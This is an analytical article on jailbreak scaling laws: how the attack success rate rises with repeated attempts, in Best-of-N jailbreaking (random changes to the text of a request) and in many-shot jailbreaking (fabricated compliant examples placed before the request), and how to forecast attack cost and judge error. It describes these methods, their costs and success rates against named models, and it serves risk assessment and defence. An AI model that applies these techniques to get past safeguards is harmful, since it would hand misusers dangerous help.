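# What predictable jailbreak scaling implies for misuse risk from future AI models

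## Jailbreaks, safeguards and how success grows with repeated attempts

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and some of what they learn would be useful to a person who wants to do harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, but none is perfect. Researchers have begun to study the failures statistically by sending a model the same harmful request many times, usually with small variations, and recording whether any attempt succeeds. The share of requests that eventually succeed rises with the number of attempts, often along a curve so smooth that measurements at a thousand attempts roughly predict the result at ten thousand. The curve has drawn attention because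 it seems to offer a way to estimate how many attempts it would take to break any safeguard, including those of future models that could do more damage.

### What safeguards do

Developers use several safeguards at once. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of government testing, companies commonly train the model to refuse malicious requests, monitor conversations to stop harmful output before the user sees it, and try to detect and ban malicious users. Some also look for attacks spreading online and patch the weaknesses behind them.

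After a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, its developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training changes the model itself and makes refusals likely, but it does not remove the knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on.

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes how the company built classifiers for its Claude models. It wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemicals. It then trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it also increased the computing required by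 23.7% and made Claude refuse slightly more harmless questions. In the newer version, a probe that needs little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which checks the question and answer together. This version increases the computing required by about 1%.

Some jailbreaks work for only one request. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, and Anthropic regards this kind as the greatest risk of real-world harm. A person attempting something difficult has dozens of questions, so a jailbreak that works for only one of them leaves most of the work undone. By the time of its report, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely.

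### Why one attempt fails and the next succeeds

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely continuation, while at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. Because each word depends on the words before it, one unlikely pick near the start can lead the model to answer a question it would usually refuse.

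Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, even without a jailbreak. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. On a single attempt, the model refused all 50. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models. For half of the requests, the stricter of their automated judges rated at least one of the 100 answers harmful. The paper describes refusal training of this sort as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". Llama 2-7B is old and weak, and the 50% figure does not carry over to current models. But for any model that samples its answers at random, a single refusal is poor evidence that it will refuse the next hundred attempts.

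Changes to the input add a second source of variation. A typing error or stray capital letter that a human reader would hardly notice still alters the model's numerical input, and so changes the probability of a refusal. An attacker who varies the request and also resamples the answer therefore draws from a much wider range of behaviour than one who only repeats the same request.

### Counting successes: ASR@N

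Researchers summarise such tests with the attack success rate, or ASR. ASR@N is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Take an invented test with five requests and four attempts at each:

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful answer | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| B | refusal | refusal | harmful answer | refusal |
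| C | refusal | harmful answer | harmful answer | refusal |
| D | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| E | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |

After one attempt, only request A has succeeded, so ASR@1 is 20%. After two attempts, A and C have succeeded, so ASR@2 is 40%, and ASR@4 is 60%. Only four of the twenty answers are harmful, or 20%, the same share as on the first attempt. ASR rose because the attacker had more chances, not because the model got weaker.

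If each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. A benchmark contains many requests, some far harder than others, and ASR@N averages over all of them.

ASR@1 can therefore mislead. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. On the first attempt, random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated attack, but by the fifteenth they had overtaken it. A developer who compared the two attacks by a single attempt would misjudge which is the greater threat from an attacker who can try many times.

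Every ASR also depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. The crudest method searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models with a family of attacks that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. The success rate was 96% under the phrase search, but 2.7% when a language model scored the same attacks for specific and convincing content. On one of the models, most of the final answers only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. Repeated attempts make the problem worse because each additional answer is another chance to count a success wrongly, and one such error is enough to mark a request as broken.

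### The Best-of-N experiment

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), whose authors included researchers at Anthropic, first measured how jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts. It used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. For each request, a program made random surface changes that left the text readable, sent the result to the model being tested and had GPT-4o grade the answer. The program repeated this until an answer counted as harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. It had no access to the model's internals and did not use failed attempts to guide later ones.

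Within 10,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%. When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered only one of the 159 requests (0.6%). After 100 attempts its figure was already 41%, more than half of the final level, and a run of that length cost $9 on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded on at least half of the requests for all eight text systems in the study. The success rate was 52% for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, an additional open-source defence, compared with 94% for a similar Llama model without it after the same number of attempts.

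Randomly altering the text of a request mattered more than repeating it. With 500 attempts per request, attacks that altered the text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as attacks that resent it unchanged, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the model's output, lowered the attack's success rate by as little as 0.7 percentage points on one model and by 27.7 on another. The method also worked with image and speech requests, though on GPT-4o images succeeded less often than text (56% against 87% after 7,200 attempts).

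Hughes and colleagues used a more careful method of judging than the phrase searches described above. Their program excluded very short answers and those that merely restated the request, and people reviewed every output it flagged. However, their standard for success was low in another respect. They counted incomplete answers that contained information relevant to the harmful request, because they reasoned that small pieces can be useful to a misuser. They report that most successes were comprehensive. Still, the 89% figure measures how often the attack produced some harmful information, and a person who needs complete and correct instructions would succeed less often.

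The shape of the curve in the 2024 paper has lasted, but its percentages describe the models of that year. They also mostly reflect refusal training, because Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers only in 2025 and the researchers had switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that a misuser would do the same. Safeguards have since diverged. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, used the same tests on four leading models to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the results, published in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

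### The fitted law

Hughes and colleagues found that the following formula fits the success rates of most models they tested:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

The left-hand side measures how far the attack is from complete success. It is zero when ASR@N is 100% and grows as the success rate falls. The right-hand side is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the remaining distance by the same proportion. The exponent b sets how fast the distance shrinks, and the constant a sets where the curve starts. The relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

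The two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% success after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, allow a rough estimate of b. In natural logarithms, the distance falls from 0.89 to 0.25 over that hundredfold increase, so b ≈ 0.28, and ten times as many attempts cut the distance to a little over half. A line through the two points gives success rates of about 62% for 1,000 attempts and 88% for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds fewer percentage points than the last (21, then 16, then 10), but success keeps rising.

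The 2024 models in the study varied a great deal in their initial resistance (a) but were similar in how quickly repeated attempts reduced it (b).

To test whether the law could predict new data, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000. For text, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. For images and speech, where the runs stopped at 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. Forecasts were accurate for models that ended with low success rates but consistently too low for models that ended with high ones, so a developer relying on them would have believed those models' safeguards to be stronger than they were.

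In the data behind the fit, the success curves for two models seem to level off at large N. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their own procedure. The program stopped working on a request once the grader marked an attempt as successful, and nobody resumed the search when a human later overruled the grader. A follow-up analysis, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), adds that the program stopped at the first success and sent attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts were not a clean set of independent trials.

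Feng and colleagues later improved on the forecast. They used a closely related law, derived from how requests differ in difficulty, to predict success at 1,000 attempts from only 100 per request, with an average error of 1.66 points. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a true power law, because in experiments on small open-weight models the exponent drifts as N grows. Both accept that success climbs predictably with N, but they disagree about what happens far beyond the measured range.

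### A jailbreak that works once may not work again

A prompt that succeeds after thousands of failed attempts usually fails when it is sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt to the same model 100 more times. Across text, images and speech, the prompts produced a harmful answer again only about 20% of the time, and for text alone about 30%. The figure ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also looked for patterns that distinguished successful prompts from unsuccessful ones and found no significant ones. Success in this experiment was therefore partly luck. The altered text raised the chance of a harmful answer, often by a lot, but did not make it the most likely outcome.

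How much an unreliable prompt hampers an attacker depends on what the attacker needs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares the usual measure, whether at least one attempt works, with a stricter one, whether every attempt works. A prompt with a 30% chance of success will work at least once in five tries 83% of the time, and in all five 0.2% of the time. The first number is the relevant one for an attacker who wants a single answer and can recognise a good one, so the prompt's unreliability is only a nuisance to them.

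The larger limitation is that Best-of-N has to start a new search for every question. It is not a universal jailbreak, and a high ASR@N does not show that one exists, because ASR@N counts each request separately. An attacker with fifty questions has to run fifty searches, and the hardest questions may use up most of the attempts. Some questions seem to be hard across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each had needed, the rankings for most pairs of models agreed closely, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

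### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can also add more examples to a single prompt. Some months before the Best-of-N paper, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported a similar regularity for this method in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They placed made-up examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the harmful question, and varied the number of examples. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently across several kinds of harmful request.

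In this power law, the number of examples, n, replaces the number of attempts, and the outcome is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. The average negative log of that probability falls as Cn^(−α) + K, where C, α and K are constants. Anil and colleagues found the same form in harmless tasks learned from examples in the prompt, which suggests that the attack exploits an ordinary and useful ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the relation on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

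Both standard safety training and training on the attack itself raised the number of examples an attacker needed, but the attack still worked once the prompt was long enough. Standard safety training changed the starting point of the curve but not its exponent. This resembles the Best-of-N result, where models differed much more in a than in b, although the two laws measure different things and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

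Defences outside the model worked better. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that classifying and modifying the prompt before the model receives it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports a substantial reduction from a simpler defence, in which the developer adds a fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt. A smooth scaling law for an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will keep working after the developer has studied it.

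Attackers can also combine methods. On the 159 HarmBench requests, many-shot prompts alone succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 6.3% of the time. When Hughes and colleagues added them to Best-of-N, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success fell from about 6,000 to 274. A curve measured for one attack therefore gives a minimum for what attackers can achieve, and a better attack can greatly reduce the number of attempts they need.

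### From the curve to the attacker's budget

Hughes and colleagues wrote that the trend indicates their method "may eventually jailbreak any target request", and added that confirming this would require testing with far more attempts. A broader inference is that if success keeps rising predictably with the number of attempts, anyone with enough money, time, attempts and accounts gets through, and a safeguard can only determine how much of these they need. That would be a grave conclusion for a future model that could give real help with a biological weapon, since only the resources required would keep its most dangerous users from getting that help.

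The inference goes well beyond the experiment. It assumes that the law holds past 10,000 attempts and for safeguards that the 2024 models did not have, that the developer lets the attempts continue, and that the resulting output is useful to the attacker. "Large enough" could also mean far more attempts than the experiment tested. On the rough line drawn above for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an attacker would need about a billion attempts per request to succeed on 99% of requests, compared with 10,000 for 78%.

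## Why success follows a power law and how far the law can be extended

Whether the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range depends on what produces that shape, and repeated attempts at a single request produce an exponential decline instead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every further attempt. With p = 0.01, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. A power law falls far more slowly. With an exponent of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of requests for which every attempt has failed, whether the attacker goes from 100 to 1,000 attempts or from a million to ten million.

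*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* confirmed the contrast in the Best-of-N data. The distance from certain success fell exponentially for each of the 159 requests, but the average over all requests followed a power law for most models. The paper found the same contrast when small language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems, so it is not unique to jailbreaks.

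### A pile-up of hard requests

Success follows a power law because requests differ enormously in difficulty. The table uses an invented set of 1,600 requests in which the number of requests halves with each tenfold drop in p. It gives the average number still unbroken after 10 to 10,000 attempts at each.

| Per-attempt success probability | Requests | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
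|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 279 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 362 | 146 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 198 | 181 | 74 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 0.00001 or less | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| All | 1,600 | 1,039 | 526 | 263 | 132 |

In each row, the number drops sharply once N passes roughly 1/p. The total, however, halves with every tenfold increase in attempts from 100 onward, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.3. After N attempts at each request, the easy ones have succeeded, and nearly all that remain have a p near or below 1/N. The total can therefore fall only as fast as the number of such requests shrinks as N grows.

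*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* turns this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each level of difficulty, so that the area under f between two values of p is the share of requests that lie between them. The share still unbroken after N attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests:

unbroken share = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1

For large N, only requests with very small p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−Np). Suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) = C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The integral then works out to

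unbroken share ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Since Γ(b) doesn't depend on N, what remains is a power law with exponent b. The theorem also holds in the other direction, under mild technical conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). (The law that Hughes and colleagues fitted uses −log(ASR) where this derivation uses the unbroken share. The two are nearly equal when success is close to 100%, but they differ at lower success rates.)

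An exponent of 1 corresponds to a flat density near zero, in the left tail of the distribution. The exponents for jailbreaks are usually smaller, so the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. At b = 0.3, lowering the threshold for "very hard" from one success in a thousand attempts to one in ten thousand removes only half the requests that previously counted as very hard.

The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original experiment, where success against it rose faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly unbreakable requests slowed the average down. A power law is therefore a sign that a model still strongly resists some requests, and its absence can be a sign that the model is weak.

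The mathematics doesn't require the difficulty of requests to be spread out in this way. The paper conjectures that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a striking pattern such as a power law. If this is right, the exponent partly reflects how the benchmark was designed. The same model would produce an exponential curve on a set of equally difficult requests.

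### Forecasting from the spread of difficulty

If the left tail determines the curve, a forecaster can estimate the tail and calculate the curve from it. The method of Feng and colleagues, called SABER, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), so near zero it has exactly the form that the theorem requires, with α as the exponent. For large N,

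1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

The forecaster makes, say, 100 attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version of the method then starts from the measured success rate at 100 attempts and uses only α to predict the rate at higher numbers of attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested this on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline takes each request's observed success rate as its true one, so it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently safe. This mistake matters because such requests are the left tail. For example, when the attack made random changes to the text sent to GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000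 under one judge was 93%, while the baseline predicted 77% and SABER predicted 89%.

They also ran the calculation backwards, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for 95% success. In three examples with 200 measured attempts per request, the estimates were 466 when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

A worked case shows how the formula behaves. Let α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation and did not measure on any model. The average request then breaks on 9% of single attempts. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, which gives:

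| Attempts per request | Unbroken share | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.69 × 0.158 = 27% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.69 × 0.063 = 11% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1.69 × 0.025 = 4% | 96% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by about 0.4. By the same formula, 99% success takes about 370,000 attempts per request and 99.9% takes more than 100 million. About 5% of the requests in this example have a p below one in 10,000, and they account for almost all of the additional attempts.

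The two parameters also explain why random changes to text, which did worse than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt, overtook it by the fifteenth. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the fitted α was 0.16 for the sophisticated attack and 0.37 for the random one. The fits imply that a single attempt succeeds on average about 27% of the time with the sophisticated attack and 15% with the random one. But the sophisticated attack tended to work either quickly or hardly at all, leaving many more requests with p close to 0. After 1,000 attempts, it had broken 75% of the requests, while the random changes had broken 93%.

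The Beta distribution is an assumption, which Feng and colleagues checked with standard statistical tests of fit. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed, apparently because too many requests had a p close to 0 or 1. Passing is modest evidence for the assumption, since 159 requests provide little information about the far left tail. The forecasts for the two combinations that failed were still fairly close, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points. The largest error, 6 points, was for the marginal combination.

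Fitting the distribution has a further advantage over drawing a straight line through the success curve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the points on such a curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, as a standard line fit assumes. The points also differ in precision. A deeper problem is that a power law may appear only at large N. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.95/N^0.8 + 0.05/N^0.1, as it might be if a small group of requests were much harder than the rest. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.13% of requests will remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The formula gives 2.1%, sixteen times as many.

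Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, but they make most of their attempts on the requests with the fewest successes so far, because knowing whether an easy request succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts barely improves a forecast for large N. On recorded attempts at jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods. The straight-line fit, as they implemented it, often predicted success rates above 100%.

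### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli disputes the power law itself. In this account, each request has a barrier that the attack must overcome, and the chance of success on one attempt, p, shrinks exponentially with the barrier's height. If the heights follow a bell curve across requests, so does the logarithm of p, which means p follows a log-normal distribution. The left tail of that distribution eventually thins out faster than any power of p, so there are fewer very hard requests than a Beta distribution would predict, and the shortage grows with difficulty. On the usual logarithmic graph, the line keeps getting steeper as N increases, and the exponent never becomes constant.

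Biroli fitted this model to five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and ran 10,000 attempts per request on two of them, both Qwen2.5 models. The main experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to its parameters. In a smaller check that randomly changed the text instead, p spread across requests in broadly the same way.

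On the 3-billion-parameter model, the local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given N) rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Those figures come from a lenient automated judge, and a handful of requests dominated the measurement at the upper end of the range. The evidence is cleaner for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 under the lenient judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 under a stricter one. No single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share anywhere in that range.

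The disagreement affects forecasts. Under the lenient judge, Biroli's formula, fitted to the first 100 attempts, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.6 on one and 1.9 on the other. A straight power-law fit had the largest worst-case error, about a factor of 20. The log-normal curve also beat the Beta curve under the stricter judge and when both judges had to agree.

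The two distributions give similar results for most of the curve. When 98% of requests have already been jailbroken, a factor of two changes the unbroken share only from 2% to 1%. The distributions differ mainly over the last few requests, and those could matter most to a misuser whose project depends on the hardest questions.

Earlier results show signs of the same steepening. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that ended with high success rates, and their curve for GPT-4o bent slightly toward faster success than a power law predicts. Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates than overestimates, as a rising exponent would produce. The evidence is still limited for leading commercial models, because nobody has published a comparable measurement of the exponent on one.

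### When one request decides the curve

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a more dramatic change. They compared plain repeated sampling with attacks that insert specially optimised text into the request. Without the inserted text, the unbroken share fell as a power law. With it, the share could fall exponentially, and they propose a formula that covers both cases:

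unbroken share ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to b, and μ depends on the best-protected request. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the attack is strong enough to keep p above some positive minimum for every request, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, bent sharply away from a straight line, while the curve for a much stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed approximately straight.

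If this held generally, a sufficiently strong attack would remove the protection that the left tail gives. Biroli offers a less alarming reading, in which the exponential stretch comes from the limited size of the test. Any real test contains a finite number of requests, so one of them is the hardest. Once attacks have succeeded on the others, the average follows the hardest request's curve, which is exponential like that of any single request. This happens at around N = 1/p for the hardest request, whatever the underlying distribution.

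To test the idea, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which happened at a larger N in larger subsets. A finite set of requests would produce this pattern, whereas a real change in the model's behaviour should appear at the same N regardless of the number of requests.

The experiment does not refute Halder and colleagues, because it did not repeat their attacks. An attack can in principle have a real minimum chance of succeeding on every request, and the attack on Llama 3 8B in the Best-of-N data may be an example. But a bend in a curve from a few hundred requests is weak evidence of such a minimum. Running the same attack on a larger set of requests would help settle whether it exists.

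### Errors of automated judges

An automated judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts, and they affect the left tail more than any other part of the curve. If a request never yields anything harmful but the judge wrongly flags 1.4% of the answers, the request has a 76% chance of being counted as broken after 100 attempts and a 98.5% chance after 300. A steady rate of false alarms gives every request a minimum p, so the curve ends exponentially, as it does with a very strong attack.

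Biroli scored the same answers from the 3-billion-parameter model with two judges. Granite Guardian, the lenient one, flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. A blind human audit of 500 answers then counted an answer as harmful if it gave even part of what the request asked for. By that standard, only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags were correct, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier and 88% when both judges agreed. On the twenty hardest requests, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers, and just 2 of 97 answers that it alone had flagged were harmful.

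The apparent outcome of the experiment depends on the choice of judge. After 10,000 attempts at each of the 400 requests, the attack had succeeded at least once on every request according to Granite Guardian, on all but 5 according to HarmBench's classifier, and on all but 39 when both judges had to agree. The first result would lead a reader to conclude that the model has no lasting resistance to this attack, but by the last count it still resisted on about a tenth of the requests.

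A stricter judge is not necessarily more accurate. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge caught, HarmBench's classifier found only 30% and Granite Guardian 85%. Of 96 audited answers that both judges had rated harmless, 3 were harmful. That sample is tiny, but both judges rated more than 95% of all answers harmless, so if even a few percent of those were harmful, the judges could have missed more harmful answers than they found. The judges also flagged some harmless answers as harmful, so the true unbroken share could be higher or lower than either judge's figure.

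The fitted exponent, α, also depends on the judge. When Feng and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with random changes to text, α was 0.81 and ASR@1000 was 98% under one judge, compared with 0.54 and 88% under the other. The fit was acceptable in both cases. A good fit therefore shows that the formula describes the judge's verdicts, but those verdicts may still be wrong.

### How far the curve can be extended

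The two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% success at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, show how quickly certainty runs out. At least three plausible curves pass through both points:

| Curve | ASR at 100,000 attempts | Attempts for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken share follows a power law | 87% | about 18 billion |
| −log(ASR) follows a power law | 88% | about 1 billion |
| p follows a log-normal distribution | 90% | about 12 million |

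The extrapolations nearly agree when extended to ten times as many attempts, but their estimates of the attempts needed for 99% success differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The data are not enough to show which is right, so the earlier figure of a billion attempts is one of several estimates consistent with the same measurements.

Extending the law tenfold is well supported as long as the model, its safeguards, the attack, the judge and the requests stay the same. Over that range, SABER and the straight-line forecasts for text were both off by less than 5 points on average. Extending it a hundredfold has been reliable on two small Qwen models, provided the curve was allowed to steepen. Beyond that, the forecast depends more on the choice of formula than on the data.

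The measurements also have limited resolution. Kazdan and colleagues note that 10,000 attempts per request are too few to reliably estimate a p below about one in 10,000, and that leading AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude higher than those tested. The number of requests also limits resolution. In a set of 159, each request is 0.6% of the total, so the 0.1% of failures in a forecast of 99.9% success amounts to less than one request. Measuring such a small failure rate requires a larger set of requests, regardless of the number of attempts per request.

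Forecasts carry over reasonably well to new requests of the same kind. When Feng and colleagues fitted SABER on only 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1, and with only 40 it rose to 2.9. Biroli fitted the log-normal model on half of the 400 requests and, under the two stricter ways of judging, predicted the unbroken share of the other half to within a factor of about 1.2.

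The fitted values of α and β do not carry over to a different kind of request. The 400 requests came from AdvBench, but Biroli also attacked the 3-billion-parameter model with 200 requests from HarmBench. According to HarmBench's classifier, 86 of those 200 had not been jailbroken after 1,950 attempts, whereas only 5 of the 400 AdvBench requests remained after 10,000. The HarmBench run was shorter, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 43% and 1%. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β are properties of the chosen requests under a given attack and judge, and may change if the requests do. A curve from a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks on biological questions, which a tester would have to measure separately.

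Developers might prefer to forecast the risk from everything users will ask after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) attempts this by estimating how the highest chance of a bad answer to any single query grows as the number of different queries increases. The paper expresses the hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, so that a developer can build the test from earlier use or a small trial release, and it suggests updating the forecast while the system is running. That hope is reasonable for accidental failures but much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a person planning an attack may ask questions that hardly anyone has asked before.

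All these forecasts also assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that use earlier failures to improve later attempts, because p then changes as the attack proceeds. Biroli likewise limits the log-normal model to attacks that treat every attempt alike. Attacks that adapt may follow a different curve. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack, including some that refine their own prompts. It fits success against the attacker's computing effort with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off.

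Curve fitting can't settle whether such a ceiling exists. The Beta and log-normal distributions both give every request some chance of breaking, so they imply that success approaches 100% with enough attempts, regardless of the data. A test of 10,000 attempts also can't reliably distinguish a request that breaks once in a billion attempts from one that never breaks.

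## Whether enough attempts break every deployed model

The success curves suggest that enough attempts will break any deployed model. If each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, however small, a long enough run of attempts will almost certainly include a success.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if p is above zero for every request, the attempts are genuinely different, and the target stays the same while the attacker works. All three conditions can fail for a deployed system. Experts have still broken nearly every system they have tested, usually by designing better attacks rather than repeating the same one.

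### Requests with no chance of success

For a bare language model, the first premise is true almost by definition. At temperature 1, any text has some chance of appearing, including a harmful answer to any request. But that chance may be too small to matter. If it is one in a trillion per attempt, an attacker making ten attempts a second would need about 3,000 years on average to succeed.

A deployed system can also have a p of exactly zero. Many programs that run language models discard the least likely words before each random pick, so some texts can never appear. A model also can't explain what it never learned, except by a fluke that the attacker couldn't recognise. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how well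 this works in practice.

Classifiers are the most important case. If a classifier blocks every wording of a particular answer, requests for that answer always fail, however often the model itself would produce it. Probably no real classifier does this for a whole domain, but one may well do it for individual requests. Developers can also block more harmful requests by accepting that some harmless ones will be blocked too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around dangerous requests to its Claude Fable 5 model. The company deliberately set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A system that refused everything would be unbreakable but useless, so the claim that every model can be broken is only interesting for systems that answer a useful range of questions.

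If a share c of requests has p = 0, ASR@N levels off at 1 − c instead of approaching 100%, but testers would struggle to notice this. The table compares two hypothetical models. In the first, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. In the second, 3% of requests can never succeed, and the rest follow a steeper power law with an exponent of about 0.41.

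| Attempts per request | ASR, slow power law | ASR, ceiling at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| 1,000 | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 100,000 | 96.8% | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.8% | 97.0% |

At the three test lengths up to 10,000 attempts, the two models differ by at most one percentage point, or one to two requests in a set of 159. Even after a million attempts, the gap is only about three requests. With enough attempts, though, an attacker gets every answer from the first model, while no number of attempts gets the last 3% from the second.

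### What a run of failures proves

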